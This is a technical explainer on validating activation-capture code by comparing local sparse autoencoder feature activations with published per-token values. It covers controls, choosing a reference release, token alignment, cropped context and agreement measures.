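# Checking activation-capture code against published sparse autoencoder features

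## What the check tests and why it needs an outside reference

Much of interpretability research consists of recording the internal vectors a language model computes as it processes text, and drawing conclusions from them. The recording code can be wrong without crashing. It may take the vector from the wrong layer, format the prompt incorrectly, or convert the vector into a number by the wrong rule, and still return numbers of the expected kind. One way to catch such mistakes is to run the code on text whose internal values someone else has already published, and compare the two sets of values token by token. No paper seems to be devoted to this procedure. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) comes close, because it locally recomputes values stored by Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing model internals.

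### From text to feature value

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a starting vector (the embedding) for each of them. A stack of transformer blocks then works on these vectors. At every token position a block computes an update, using the vector at that position and the vectors at earlier positions, and adds the update to what was there before:

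h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + B_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the vector after block ℓ and B_ℓ is that block's output. The running sum at a token position is called the residual stream. Because the blocks only add to it, the vector has the same number of entries throughout the model. GPT-2 small, a much-studied OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 blocks and 768-entry vectors, so each token has 13 residual vectors, one before the first block and one after each block.

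Activation capture means recording such vectors while the model processes text. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which looks for internal signs of a model's errors, records every layer and counts the embedding as layer 0. For a prompt of T tokens, each layer yields a table with T rows and one column per vector entry. Other projects record a single layer, which is set by one integer in one line of code.

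The individual entries of a residual vector rarely mean anything to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the vector as a few active entries of a much larger learned dictionary. It has two halves. The encoder converts a captured vector x into a list of feature activations, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of x from that list:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

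x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices, b_enc and b_dec are constant vectors, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The simplest version of σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f(x) is one feature's activation at one token. The difference between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error.

Suppose that the residual vector has two entries and the SAE has three features, with encoder rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1) and biases −1, −1 and 0. At some token, the correct layer holds x = (3, 0.5). The encoder computes 2, −0.5 and −2.5, then sets the negative values to zero, so the activations are (2, 0, 0). Now suppose that the code captures the next layer by mistake, where the vector is (1.5, 2.5). The activations become (0.5, 1.5, 1). These look plausible, since none is negative or absurdly large and the first feature still fires. To notice the error, someone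 would have to know already that the first feature should be 2 at this token.

### Positive and negative controls

Laboratory scientists have long dealt with this problem by running samples whose results they already know. *The controls that got out of control* divides such tests into negative controls, which should not be affected by what the experiment varies, and positive controls, which apply a treatment known to produce an effect to show that the experiment can detect one.

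An eye-irritation test on cow corneas is a good example because it includes both controls in the same run. Laboratories put a substance on the cornea and measure, among other things, how cloudy it becomes. *Laser Light-Based Opacitometer ‘Peira LLBO 180’* describes a negative control of 0.9% salt water, which gives a baseline and helps detect test conditions that cause irritation by themselves. The positive control for liquids is typically pure ethanol, a known irritant. If the ethanol-treated cornea stays clear, the instrument or the procedure must be at fault, and that day's readings for the unknown substance are suspect too. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* makes the same point about experiments on bacterial films, where the result of interest may be unreliable if either control gives an unexpected result.

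The comparison with published feature activations is a positive control. The text is the known sample, the feature is the quantity to measure, and the published per-token activations are the reading that a working apparatus should return. The comparison gives more than a yes-or-no result. *RIPOSTE*, a framework for planning laboratory research, notes that checks on quantitative instruments usually involve samples at two or more concentrations across the measuring range. A published passage often provides a similar range, since the feature may be inactive on most tokens, weakly active on some and strongly active on one or two.

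The check also needs a negative control, such as a deliberately mismatched feature. The researcher compares the local values of one feature with the published values of another on the same text, and should find no agreement. This control is useful because unrelated sparse features can appear to agree when both are zero on most tokens. For example, if one feature fires only on the fourth token of a 20-token passage and an unrelated one fires only on the eleventh, both are zero on the other 18, so their values match on 90% of the tokens. Without this comparison, a researcher could mistake a 90% match for the correct feature for evidence that the code works.

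Chen illustrates each control on a related problem, whether a scoring model can use a written explanation to predict where a feature fires. One scorer's mean correlation over 49 features was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so its predictions depended on the content of the explanations. Chen also tested for harm to the ranking of features and did not demonstrate any, but acknowledges that this test had no positive control on real data. It is therefore unclear whether the test could have detected a partial reordering.

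### Why capture errors raise no alarm

Software usually stops when an input is missing or has the wrong type or shape, but a residual vector from the wrong layer has none of these defects. *MURANO* (2026), a toolkit for assembling interpretability experiments from reusable steps, checks before each step that the required inputs exist and match their declared types. A layer-8 vector used in place of a layer-7 vector would presumably pass this check, since it has the right type.

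Such faults occur in working research code. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of the internal signals of language models that grade reasoning, rebuilds the grading prompt from scratch before capturing activations. A different tokenizer, model checkpoint or prefilled opening of the answer would shift the token position from which the code takes its vector, "with no visible symptom downstream". The extractor therefore runs only if it can reproduce the original prompt. Earlier in the same project, the code used the wrong size for the attention heads, the parallel subunits inside a block, and split real heads in half. No error appeared because 768 numbers divide evenly into either 12 groups of 64 or 24 groups of 32. The team added each of its checks only after a failure.

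A bad capture often doesn't spoil the results. For example, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, on captured vectors to predict some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. If the code captures the wrong layer, it does so in both training and testing, so the probe adapts to the vectors it gets. Neighbouring layers also share most of their content, because each block adds to the stream rather than starting afresh. The probe may therefore score well even if the claim that the property is readable at layer 7 is false. This is reasoning from how the model is built, and how much a given shift lowers accuracy will vary.

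Some measurements suggest that a good downstream result is weak evidence that the SAE readout is correct. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) looks for traces of supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) in the activations of 32 SAE features. The separation it reports persisted when a random dictionary replaced the trained SAE dictionary. The paper tested only one random dictionary, so the result may not hold for others. But if random directions support the same detection, then successful detection is not proof that the encoder was correct.

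### Features that look meaningful in untrained models

The remaining way to spot an error is to check whether the features look wrong. This assumes that the pipeline is reading something real if a feature's top-activating examples all contain the same word and an automated scorer finds its description accurate. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested a more extreme version of this assumption by training SAEs on the activations of untrained transformers.

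They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they took the normal trained model and four altered versions, captured residual stream vectors on 100 million tokens of web text, and trained separate SAEs on each version at a range of layers. The SAEs had 64 times as many features as the residual vector has entries and kept 32 of them active per token. The researchers drew 100 features at random from each SAE. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write an explanation of each feature, then tested the explanations with a method called fuzzing. In this test, the same model was given passages with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to classify the marks as correct or incorrect. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

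The trained and randomised models scored much closer to each other than to the noise control across model sizes and layers. The paper plots these aggregate results as curves and also prints individual scores for 16 randomly sampled features per version of Pythia-6.9B. The last column below averages those individual scores; the paper does not report these averages.

| Version of the model | What differs from the trained model | Mean fuzzing score, 16 features |
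|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | 0.85 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random weights everywhere except the embedding and unembedding matrices | 0.87 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | Random weights everywhere | 0.87 |
| Step 0 | Original weights before any training | 0.84 |
| Noise control | Trained weights, but fresh random noise replaces each token's embedding at every occurrence | 0.49 |

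Sixteen features are too small a sample for the difference between 0.85 and 0.87 to matter, but the difference between all four scores and the noise control does. The individual features look just as persuasive. For example, in one fully re-randomised model, a layer-24 feature fires on the word "vegetables" in passage after passage and scores 0.960.

The two groups of features differ, but the score does not show it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. In trained models the spread grows with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, whereas in randomised models each feature stays tied to one or a few tokens. A random network still gives the same word a recognisable vector, and an SAE can pick that up. The researchers claim only that aggregate scores do not show SAEs finding more than this in trained models,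 not that SAEs find nothing more.

These results apply only partly to faulty capture code. The researchers trained and tested each SAE on the same model, while a capture bug usually feeds unfamiliar vectors to an SAE that has already been trained. The closest parallel is training a new SAE on wrongly captured vectors. Still, the score collapsed only when a token no longer had a consistent embedding. A wrong layer index leaves the link between token and vector largely intact, so there is little reason to expect the score to reveal the error.

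Chen gives another reason to distrust the scores. On Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 small features, a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the explanation, reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that did the original scoring reach 0.838. The runs do not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the pipeline's code. A second rule, which uses only the number of marks and so does not depend on their reconstructed positions, reaches 0.969.

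### What agreement and disagreement mean

Running the same code again does not help either, since it will repeat the same mistake. All these cases need a number that the researcher's own code did not produce. Published per-token activations supply one, provided that the local run uses the publisher's SAE weights. A retrained SAE will not work, because feature 500 in one SAE may have no counterpart in another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights learned different sets of features. In one case, SAEs with 131,000 features trained on a component of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them.

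If the local and published values match on many tokens, at high, low and zero activation, the most likely explanation is that both pipelines do the same thing. A wrong layer or a misplaced token could produce one matching value by chance, but is unlikely to produce a whole series. The match covers only the steps that the two pipelines share. Chen recomputed the published scores of a GPT-4-based simulator from its stored predictions and matched them to within 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for each of 400 neurons, but describes this as a check of the pooling convention, not of the simulator. A match also does not prove that the shared procedure is right. If both pipelines rely on the same faulty library, they will produce the same wrong values.

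A mismatch shows that the pipelines differ, but not which one is at fault. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) rebuilt a published neural network that predicts a robot's movements. It checked parameter counts first, then outputs, which matched the released module bit for bit, and later the training losses and gradients. The audit also found two defects in the released pipeline and several places where the released code departs from the papers that describe it. An auditor who assumed the release was correct would have copied the defects or blamed the rebuild for them. With SAE features, the local script is still probably the one at fault, since it is usually newer and fewer people have used it, but the comparison alone cannot establish that.

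## Which published features can serve as a reference

To check capture code against published activations, a researcher has to repeat the publisher's calculation on the publisher's text. This requires the SAE's weights, the exact version of the language model, the place in the model where the publisher recorded the vectors, the conventions used in training the SAE, and stored text with an activation for each token. Many releases include only some of these.

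### What a reference must supply

With the weights alone, a researcher can compute feature activations for any text but has nothing to compare them with. Conversely, Anthropic has described many features of its Claude 3 Sonnet model, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but outsiders cannot record that model's activations. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) therefore had to test Anthropic's claims on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using the public SAEs for it.

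The exact model version matters because one name often covers several sets of weights. Developers usually release a base model, which continues text, and a chat-tuned version, trained further to answer messages. Documentation can mix them up. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* is the download page for SAEs for the chat-tuned Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, but one line attributes the residual stream SAEs to the base model with 270 million. The page's loading example also requests layer 12 from a folder that holds only four layers, which *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists as 9, 17, 22 and 29 for the 4B model. Both errors may be left over from a template. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* similarly attributes the same example features, some of them from layer 53, first to the 27B model and then to the 270M one.

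Inspecting the weights can settle some of these questions. The 4B and 270M models have residual vectors of different lengths, so applying an SAE for one to vectors from the other raises an error. The base and chat-tuned 4B models have vectors of the same length, so a swap between them raises no error. It may even produce partial agreement, because McDougall and colleagues made the chat-tuned SAEs by training the base SAEs further on chat data. A feature may therefore keep much of its meaning under the same index.

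The capture site is the point in the model where the code records the vector. Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs for three sites in each block: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP (the part of a block that processes each token position separately) and the residual stream after the MLP. It also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict the MLP's output from its input rather than reconstruct their own input. A transcoder feature therefore can't serve as a reference for code that captures the residual stream after a block. Even for residual SAEs, a layer number is not enough to identify the capture site. The GPT-2 small SAE for layer 8 reads the vector entering block 8, while the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 20 reads the vector leaving block 20.

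Training conventions include the start token, the length of the training passages, any scaling of the vectors and the function that sets small values to zero. Researchers should take these from the release, because later papers often simplify them. For instance, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) first describes SAEs with an encoder that replaces negative values with zero, then turns to Gemma Scope 2, whose encoders also remove positive values below a learned threshold. A script based on the simpler formula would report small activations where the released encoder outputs zeros.

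### The main releases

Five suites of residual stream SAEs are natural candidates. One advantage of Joseph Bloom's 2024 SAEs for GPT-2 small is that Chen has already recomputed published values for the layer-8 SAE. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers Google's Gemma 2 models, and Gemma Scope 2 extends the coverage to Gemma 3. Llama Scope, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, covers Llama 3.1 8B. The newest suite, described in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) by Alibaba's Qwen team, has 14 groups of SAEs for seven models.

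| Release | Models | Base or chat-tuned | Layers | Activation function | Stored per-token examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small residual SAEs | GPT-2 small | Base | All | ReLU (negative values become zero) | Public for layer 8 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Mostly base, some chat-tuned | All for 2B and 9B, selected for 27B | JumpReLU (values below a learned threshold become zero) | Public for layer 20 of the 2B model |
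| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Both | All | JumpReLU | On Neuronpedia; check the feature's record |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Base | All 32 | Missing from the Neuronpedia page | On Neuronpedia; check the feature's record |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Base, except Qwen3.5-27B | All | Top-k (only the 50 or 100 largest values remain) | On Neuronpedia; check the feature's record |

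The evidence for the entries in the last column varies. Chen downloaded stored passages and activations for 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 features and 12 Gemma features, so examples for those two SAEs are public. Neuronpedia hosts the other three suites and advertises top activations on its feature pages, but some layers or features may have no stored examples. Requesting a feature's record will show whether it has any.

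The text of a feature page is less reliable. Neuronpedia's page for feature 7064 in the Gemma Scope layer-20 SAE says "No Known Activations" but lists an activation density, the share of tokens on which the feature fires, of 0.142%. If that density was measured on the 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens listed on the same page, the feature fired on about 6,700 tokens.

A first-token activation from Qwen-Scope is a poor reference, even if it has been published. Qwen-Scope removed vectors with extreme norms from its training data, and in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B many of these came from the first token, so the SAEs were trained on few of them. Qwen-Scope also used private text for training, but the check needs only the finished SAE and a public passage.

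By October 2026, Neuronpedia also listed SAEs for newer models, including Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, Olmo 3 and gpt-oss. These are worth considering for research on those models, subject to the same check for stored examples. The site also hosts probes and custom vectors, but these involve different calculations, so reproducing their values would not test the SAE encoder.

### Stored records and live values

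Neuronpedia identifies a feature by its model, its SAE and its index within that SAE. The site lists at least three SAE releases for GPT-2 small, so "GPT-2 small, layer 8, feature 650" could refer to several unrelated features. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, anyone can get a feature's data as JSON by inserting `/api/feature/` after the site's domain in the address of the feature page. This is enough for checking a few dozen features. For larger jobs, Neuronpedia offers complete downloads for some SAEs and takes requests for others, which it can usually fulfil within 48 hours, according to its *API and Exports*.

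The record contains values the publisher has already computed, but Neuronpedia can also compute activations on request for text a user supplies. *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) describes a feature that seemed to fire on words starting with "z". Lin sent 427 such words from a Scrabble list to the activation-testing interface, and the feature fired on all of them. A researcher can use the same interface to get outside values for a sentence that isn't in any stored example.

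Stored values are the better starting point because the text and the numbers stay fixed. A live value depends on the software running on the server that day and on how the server tokenises the submitted text. Chen joined stored snippets into longer passages and sent them to the live interface. The server tokenised the joined text afresh, and 359 of the 392 passages contained garbled characters. The activations were valid for the garbled text, but not for the sentences Chen meant to send. A researcher should therefore save the tokens returned with live values and use them in the local run.

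Search results need similar caution because filters can hide features whose activations are above zero. Neuronpedia's search by token lets users hide features that fire very often, and hide the start token, whose activations can be large enough to obscure those of other tokens. Checking a feature's own record or testing its activation directly avoids this ambiguity.

### Settings on the feature page

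Neuronpedia's pages vary in how much detail they give about the calculation. The page for the Gemma feature above is one of the fuller ones. It specifies the SAE file, including its width (about 16,000 features) and its average number of active features per token (71). It also lists the capture site (`blocks.20.hook_resid_post`), the number format (32-bit) and the source of the text (the Pile, a public dataset).

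The page lists a context size of 1,024 tokens, which appears to describe the SAE's training, but the dashboard examples come from prompts of 128 tokens. The local run should use the dashboard's prompt length, since that limited the context available to the model. The page also lists the architecture as "jumprelu" and the activation function as "relu", so a script that reads only the second field would omit the threshold.

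By contrast, Neuronpedia's page for feature 82294 in a Llama Scope layer-17 SAE gives the dataset name and the number of prompts (24,576, each 128 tokens long) but shows "No Configuration Found", so the researcher must find the capture site and activation function in the files that accompany the weights. The feature's density is 0.003%, or roughly 90 tokens out of 3.1 million if the figure refers to those prompts, so there may be few examples to choose from.

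A feature page for a chat-tuned model may also take its examples from ordinary text. Neuronpedia, for instance, lists the Pile as the source of the text for one feature of the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B model. Such examples can test the capture code, but they may not contain a chat template.

### The format of stored passages

Stored passages are often fragments. Chen examined the examples in Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs. For the GPT-2 layer-8 SAE, each run typically has 20 passages on which the feature fires and five on which it does not. Nearly all are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of the activating passages the strongest activation is on the ninth token, in the centre. The Gemma layer-20 runs have passages of 127 tokens, and the strongest activation can be anywhere in the passage. The Gemma runs are newer, so the difference may reflect a change in Neuronpedia's pipeline more than a difference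 between the models.

The longer passages provide many more values to compare. The scoring code takes the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounds it up, and marks that many tokens in each non-activating passage. Chen reports averages of 3.6 marks for GPT-2 and 19.9 for Gemma. Allowing for the rounding, an activating passage has about three non-zero activations for GPT-2 and about 19 for Gemma. With 20 activating passages, a GPT-2 feature still has around 60 non-zero values, which is plenty for a first check.

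Another drawback of a short passage is that the publisher may have run the model on more text than the record contains. Suppose a feature peaks on token 60 of a 128-token prompt. The 17-token crop keeps tokens 52 to 68, so a local run on the crop has only eight tokens before the peak, whereas the original run had 59. A feature that depends on an earlier sentence may have a different value even if the capture code is correct. Longer passages reduce this problem but do not always remove it, because they may also be part of a longer document.

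The records need some cleaning before use. Among Chen's first 50 GPT-2 features, three had snippets that were not 17 tokens long, six in total, so a script that assumes a fixed length would fail or misalign them. The way the site stores its runs can also produce duplicates. Each of the 500 random GPT-2 features has 25 snippets, but together the features have 1,001 scoring runs, so a script that collects examples run by run would count most snippets twice. The script should keep one copy of each token sequence per feature and reject any record whose activation and token counts differ.

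Researchers who want to publish their test should also consider the text's licence, which Neuronpedia does not state. Chen's solution is to release a hash of each snippet, a short code computed from its content, and let users download the text again. The hash also shows whether the stored snippet has changed.

### Choosing the features

A good test set contains several features from each layer. Each feature depends only on the residual vector's component along one direction, given by the feature's row of the encoder, so an error that leaves that component unchanged will not affect the feature's value. In the small SAE from the previous section, the first feature depends only on the vector's first entry, and the correct vector (3, 0.5) gives activations (2, 0, 0). If faulty code returns (3, 2.5) instead, the activations are (2, 1.5, 0), and a test on the first feature alone would still pass.

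The set should also cover at least two layers. Suppose a bug makes a function return the vector from layer 8 whatever layer number it is given. The function will pass every test at layer 8, however many features the researcher tries, and fail at any other layer where the vector differs noticeably. If the research concerns a particular layer, the set should include it.

The reference set should include some features that respond to single words and others that respond to context. Ronge and colleagues give an example of each from Llama Scope. Feature 9463 in layer 18 fires on "coffee" even in a string of nonsense words. Feature 17320 in layer 17 fires on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa", but not in "zebras from Africa". Single-word features work well on short crops because they depend less on text outside the crop. But a check that uses only these features could miss a fault that stops the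 model from using earlier tokens properly, such as code that runs each word separately. Context-dependent features can reveal such a fault if the stored passage includes the words they depend on.

Features that fire on nearly every token are poor references. Ronge and colleagues list six with densities above 90%, including one in layer 15 that supposedly detects mentions of climate change and fires on 96.67% of tokens. Two unrelated firing patterns with that density would agree on about 94% of tokens by chance. Comparing exact activation values gives more information, but the feature has few zeros with which to test the encoder's cutoff. The feature page lists density, so these features are easy to exclude.

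Features whose largest activation occurs on the start token also make poor references, except when testing that token. One layer-20 feature has a label about weight loss and body shaping but reaches its maximum of 100.5 only at the start of the text. If the stored passage omits the start token, the remaining activations may be tiny by comparison.

### Why labels are not enough

A feature's stored activations are a more reliable reference than its label. On Neuronpedia, a language model usually writes the label after reading some top-activating passages, and it may misidentify what those passages have in common. A feature labeled "references to coffee" may therefore fail to fire on a sentence about coffee even when the capture code is correct.

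Ronge and colleagues found this problem with feature 30028 in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B. It is labeled "references to coffee", but it fires on the token "coff", in "coffin" as well as "coffee". The researchers confirmed the pattern by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model generates text. They gave the model the opening of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin", but it produced "casket" when they suppressed the feature. Another feature, whose label is about Morocco, also fires on words such as "morsel" and "morals".

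A wrong label can cause a false alarm when a researcher tests capture code. If the researcher uses a sentence about coffins as a negative control and the feature fires, the code appears broken even though it returned the correct value. Published activations for a passage containing "coffin" would prevent this mistake.

A feature's label can be broadly right without showing which tokens activate the feature. Every feature that Ronge and colleagues found active on "cappuccino" fires only on the token "app". A researcher who captured only the word's last token would get zero, and could not tell from the label whether this was correct. Labels also don't reliably distinguish between features. Features in layers 6, 19 and 29 are all labelled "references to coffee" but respond differently to the same passage. For each of five coffee features in layer 18, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit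 the label. After rescaling the activations, they found that the feature for coffee's "cultural significance" responded less to its own terms than three of the other four features did.

Ronge and colleagues selected these cases by hand, so the cases show that labels can mislead but not how often. Many labels in their study were accurate, and labels remain useful for finding candidates. The final choice should depend on the stored passages, where the researcher can see which tokens activate the feature and how strongly. The paper's example passages cannot replace the stored ones because they show activation strength as shading, without a number for each token.

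## Running the comparison token by token

The comparison takes seven steps once the features are chosen and their passages downloaded. The function that runs the model and captures activations should be the one the research uses, because a script written only for the check could pass even if the research code is broken.

1. Fetch the feature's stored passages, each with its tokens and one published activation per token.
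2. Convert each stored token to its ID, the integer that the model takes as input.
3. Run the model once on the whole passage, with a start token in front if the publisher used one.
4. Capture the residual vectors at the publisher's capture site.
5. Apply the SAE's encoder to each vector and keep the entry for the chosen feature.
6. Line up the local values with the published ones, dropping any position the publisher did not store.
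7. Compare the two lists.

In pseudocode, with placeholder names:

```
for passage in fetch_passages(feature):
    ids = [token_id(s) for s in passage.tokens]
    assert [token_text(i) for i in ids] == passage.tokens

    vectors = capture(model, [START] + ids, site)
    local = encode(sae, vectors)[:, feature]
    local = local[1:]              # drop the start token's value

    assert len(local) == len(passage.values)
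    compare(passage.values, local)
```

The code assumes that the publisher ran the model with a start token but left it out of the stored passage. If the stored tokens already include it, the script should not add another or drop the first value. On the same crops, Chen got a median correlation of 0.978 with the start token and 0.082 without it.

*Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) from Gemma Scope* (Wu, 2024), a Stanford tutorial notebook, runs Gemma 2 2B on the question "Would you be able to travel through time using a wormhole?" and applies the layer-20 SAE. It captures the vectors with pyvene, a library for reading and changing a model's internal vectors. For each of the 14 tokens, it compares the number of features above 1 and the index of the strongest feature with the Gemma Scope tutorial's results. All 28 numbers match. With about 16,000 features, 14 matching indices are very unlikely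 to be luck. But the notebook doesn't compare the activation values. If every activation were 1% too high, the strongest features would stay the same and the counts would barely change.

Counts of active features can also reveal a wrong model version. In *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, a post on Hugging Face, ShayanShamsi describes running the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B with an SAE for the base model. The SAE's file name gives an average of 68 active features per token. ShayanShamsi's counts average about 105 after the first token, even without activations of 1 or less. Google replied that this is expected because chat-tuned models generally have larger activations, so more features fire. Different text could also change the average, so it is better to compare counts on the same passage.

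### Why the exact text matters

It would be easier to write a new sentence about the feature's apparent topic and see whether the feature fires. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how reliably features fire on new text of this kind. For each feature, they collected 15 passages on which it fires and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires.

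Most features did well, but some that looked easy to interpret did not. In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million features, 1,347 of the features tested had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 in those with about 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Seven SAE designs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M showed a similar decline with width.

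Poorly written passages do not seem to explain most of the failures. In a blind test, human judges compared 62 of the passages that had failed to activate a feature with real examples of that feature. They rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples of the same feature. The key word's position may explain some failures, since the new passages often put it near the beginning, where features failed to fire more often.

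A zero on a new sentence is hard to interpret when testing capture code. If a feature fires on 86% of suitable sentences, about the average for the widest SAEs, correct code will still return zero on about one sentence in seven. A non-zero value isn't much more informative, because there is no published number to compare it with. Running the published passage avoids both problems because its activations are already known, but only if the researcher leaves the text unchanged. Correcting a typo, straightening a quotation mark or removing a leading space can change the tokens and therefore the activations.

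### Matching the tokens

Stored passages usually list tokens as pieces of text. If these pieces are joined and tokenized again, the tokenizer may divide the text differently. For example, if one snippet ends with " the" and the next begins with "ir", the joined text contains " their", which is a single GPT-2 token, so every later activation is one position off. A crop that begins in the middle of a word may also be divided differently, because the original division depended on the whole word.

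Characters outside basic English text cause another problem, because GPT-2's tokenizer works on bytes. It splits the three bytes of a curly apostrophe between two tokens. Neither token is a complete character, so each normally prints as the replacement symbol �, and joining the two symbols does not restore the apostrophe. This may explain the garbled characters in the passages that Chen joined as text, since web text contains many curly quotation marks.

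Some pages also change the text for display. Stanford NLP's *Concept* page for numerical values and measurements shows each space as ▁, and one of its passages begins mid-word with "er's▁fee▁of▁$2000". A script has to turn these marks back into spaces or use a vocabulary whose tokens are written the same way.

It is safer to look up each stored piece in the model's vocabulary and confirm that the resulting IDs print as the same pieces. This doesn't work for �, because many different tokens print that way. The script should discard passages containing � unless the original text is available.

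Publishers could avoid the problem by storing token IDs. Apollo Research's *dashboard feature 447* lists an ID beside each GPT-2 token and its activation. One token looks blank, and only its ID, 198, identifies it as a line break. But some activations on the page are negative, so they cannot come from an SAE that replaces negative values with zero.

For live values, Neuronpedia's *Inference Server* has a function that returns the server's tokens for any text. Researchers can compare these with their own tokens before requesting activations.

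Values can also become misaligned after the model has run, especially on servers that handle many prompts at once. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes this problem in a project that recorded vectors for 3 billion tokens from the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking. The server software joins tokens from unrelated prompts into one table and splits long prompts across several runs. If a 17-token passage and a 20-token passage share a table, row 20 belongs to the third token of the second passage. Goodfire's code therefore separates the sequences again and labels each with its ID and token positions.

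A researcher can test code that runs on such a server by sending a published passage alone and then again among other prompts. An error in assigning rows to prompts may appear only in the second run.

### Context missing from crops

Even with the right tokens, the context missing from a crop can change the activation values. When Tian and colleagues shortened their examples to ten tokens on either side of the activating token, many features stopped firing on their own examples. They excluded any feature that fired on fewer than 90% of its shortened passages, which removed 51% of the features they checked in the Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million. Their sensitivity figures therefore apply only to features that usually still fire after cropping. If a local run on a crop returns zero for a token with a published activation of 12, the code may still be correct.

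Chen found a smaller effect for GPT-2 small. The correlation was 0.978 on 17-token crops and 0.999 on longer passages, for which Neuronpedia's server had computed activations from the full text. Missing context is a likely reason for the difference, but Chen doesn't test this, and the passages also differed in length and wording. The longer passages were the joined ones, and most were garbled, but that need not reduce agreement if both computations use the same tokens.

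With live inference, the server and the local run have the same context, as long as the local run uses the tokens the server returns. If the text before a crop is lost, the researcher can send the crop alone, and the local values should still match the server's because both are computed without the missing text. If the local values match the live ones but not the stored activations, missing context is the likely cause. If they match neither, the researcher should look for a fault in the code or the settings.

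Neuronpedia saves search results and serves them again later, but it does not save one-time activation tests on a feature. Testing a single feature is therefore the better way to get a fresh value.

Newer records may avoid the problem. Chen's Gemma passages are one token shorter than the dashboard prompts that Neuronpedia lists for Gemma Scope features at the same layer. If the extra token is the start token, the stored passage contains all the text the model received.

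### Measures of agreement

Let p_t be the published activation at token t and q_t the local one, with averages p̄ and q̄ over the passage. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two lists follow a straight line:

r = Σ(p_t − p̄)(q_t − q̄) / √[Σ(p_t − p̄)² × Σ(q_t − q̄)²]

It is 1 if the local values lie exactly on a rising line when plotted against the published ones, whatever the line's steepness or height. It therefore does not reveal whether the local values are all too large by the same factor or the same amount. The regression slope, which is the steepness of the best-fitting line, reveals the factor:

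b = Σ(p_t − p̄)(q_t − q̄) / Σ(p_t − p̄)²

Adding a constant to every local value changes the line's intercept, q̄ − b·p̄, but not the correlation r or the slope b. If the two pipelines agree, the slope should be 1 and the intercept 0. The slope can also be close to 1 when individual values are badly wrong but their errors cancel out in the fit, so it is useful only alongside the correlation.

A simpler measure is the position of the peak, which is the token with the largest activation. It reveals a shift if the passage has one clear peak, but it contains no information about the other tokens.

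The overlap of active tokens is the number of tokens active in both lists divided by the number active in at least one. Unlike a plain count of matching tokens, it excludes tokens that are zero in both lists. It doesn't depend on the size of the activations.

The largest relative error is the largest value of |q_t − p_t| / p_t over tokens with a published activation above zero. The formula would divide by zero on tokens with a published activation of zero, so the script should separately record the largest local activation on those tokens.

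An example shows why one measure is not enough. Suppose the published values for a six-token passage are (0, 0, 4, 12, 3, 0). The table compares them with six possible sets of local values.

| Local values | Correlation | Slope | Peak token | Overlap | Largest relative error | Largest value on a published zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: (0, 0, 4, 12, 3, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 | 1.00 | 0% | 0 |
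| Doubled: (0, 0, 8, 24, 6, 0) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 | 100% | 0 |
| One token late: (0, 0, 0, 4, 12, 3) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 5 | 0.50 | 300% | 3 |
| Spurious first value: (90, 0, 4, 12, 3, 0) | −0.21 | −1.62 | 1 | 0.75 | 0% | 90 |
| Small extra values: (0.3, 0.2, 4, 12, 3, 0.4) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 4 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.4 |
| Different feature: (0, 7, 0, 0, 0, 2) | −0.43 | −0.26 | 2 | 0.00 | 100% | 7 |

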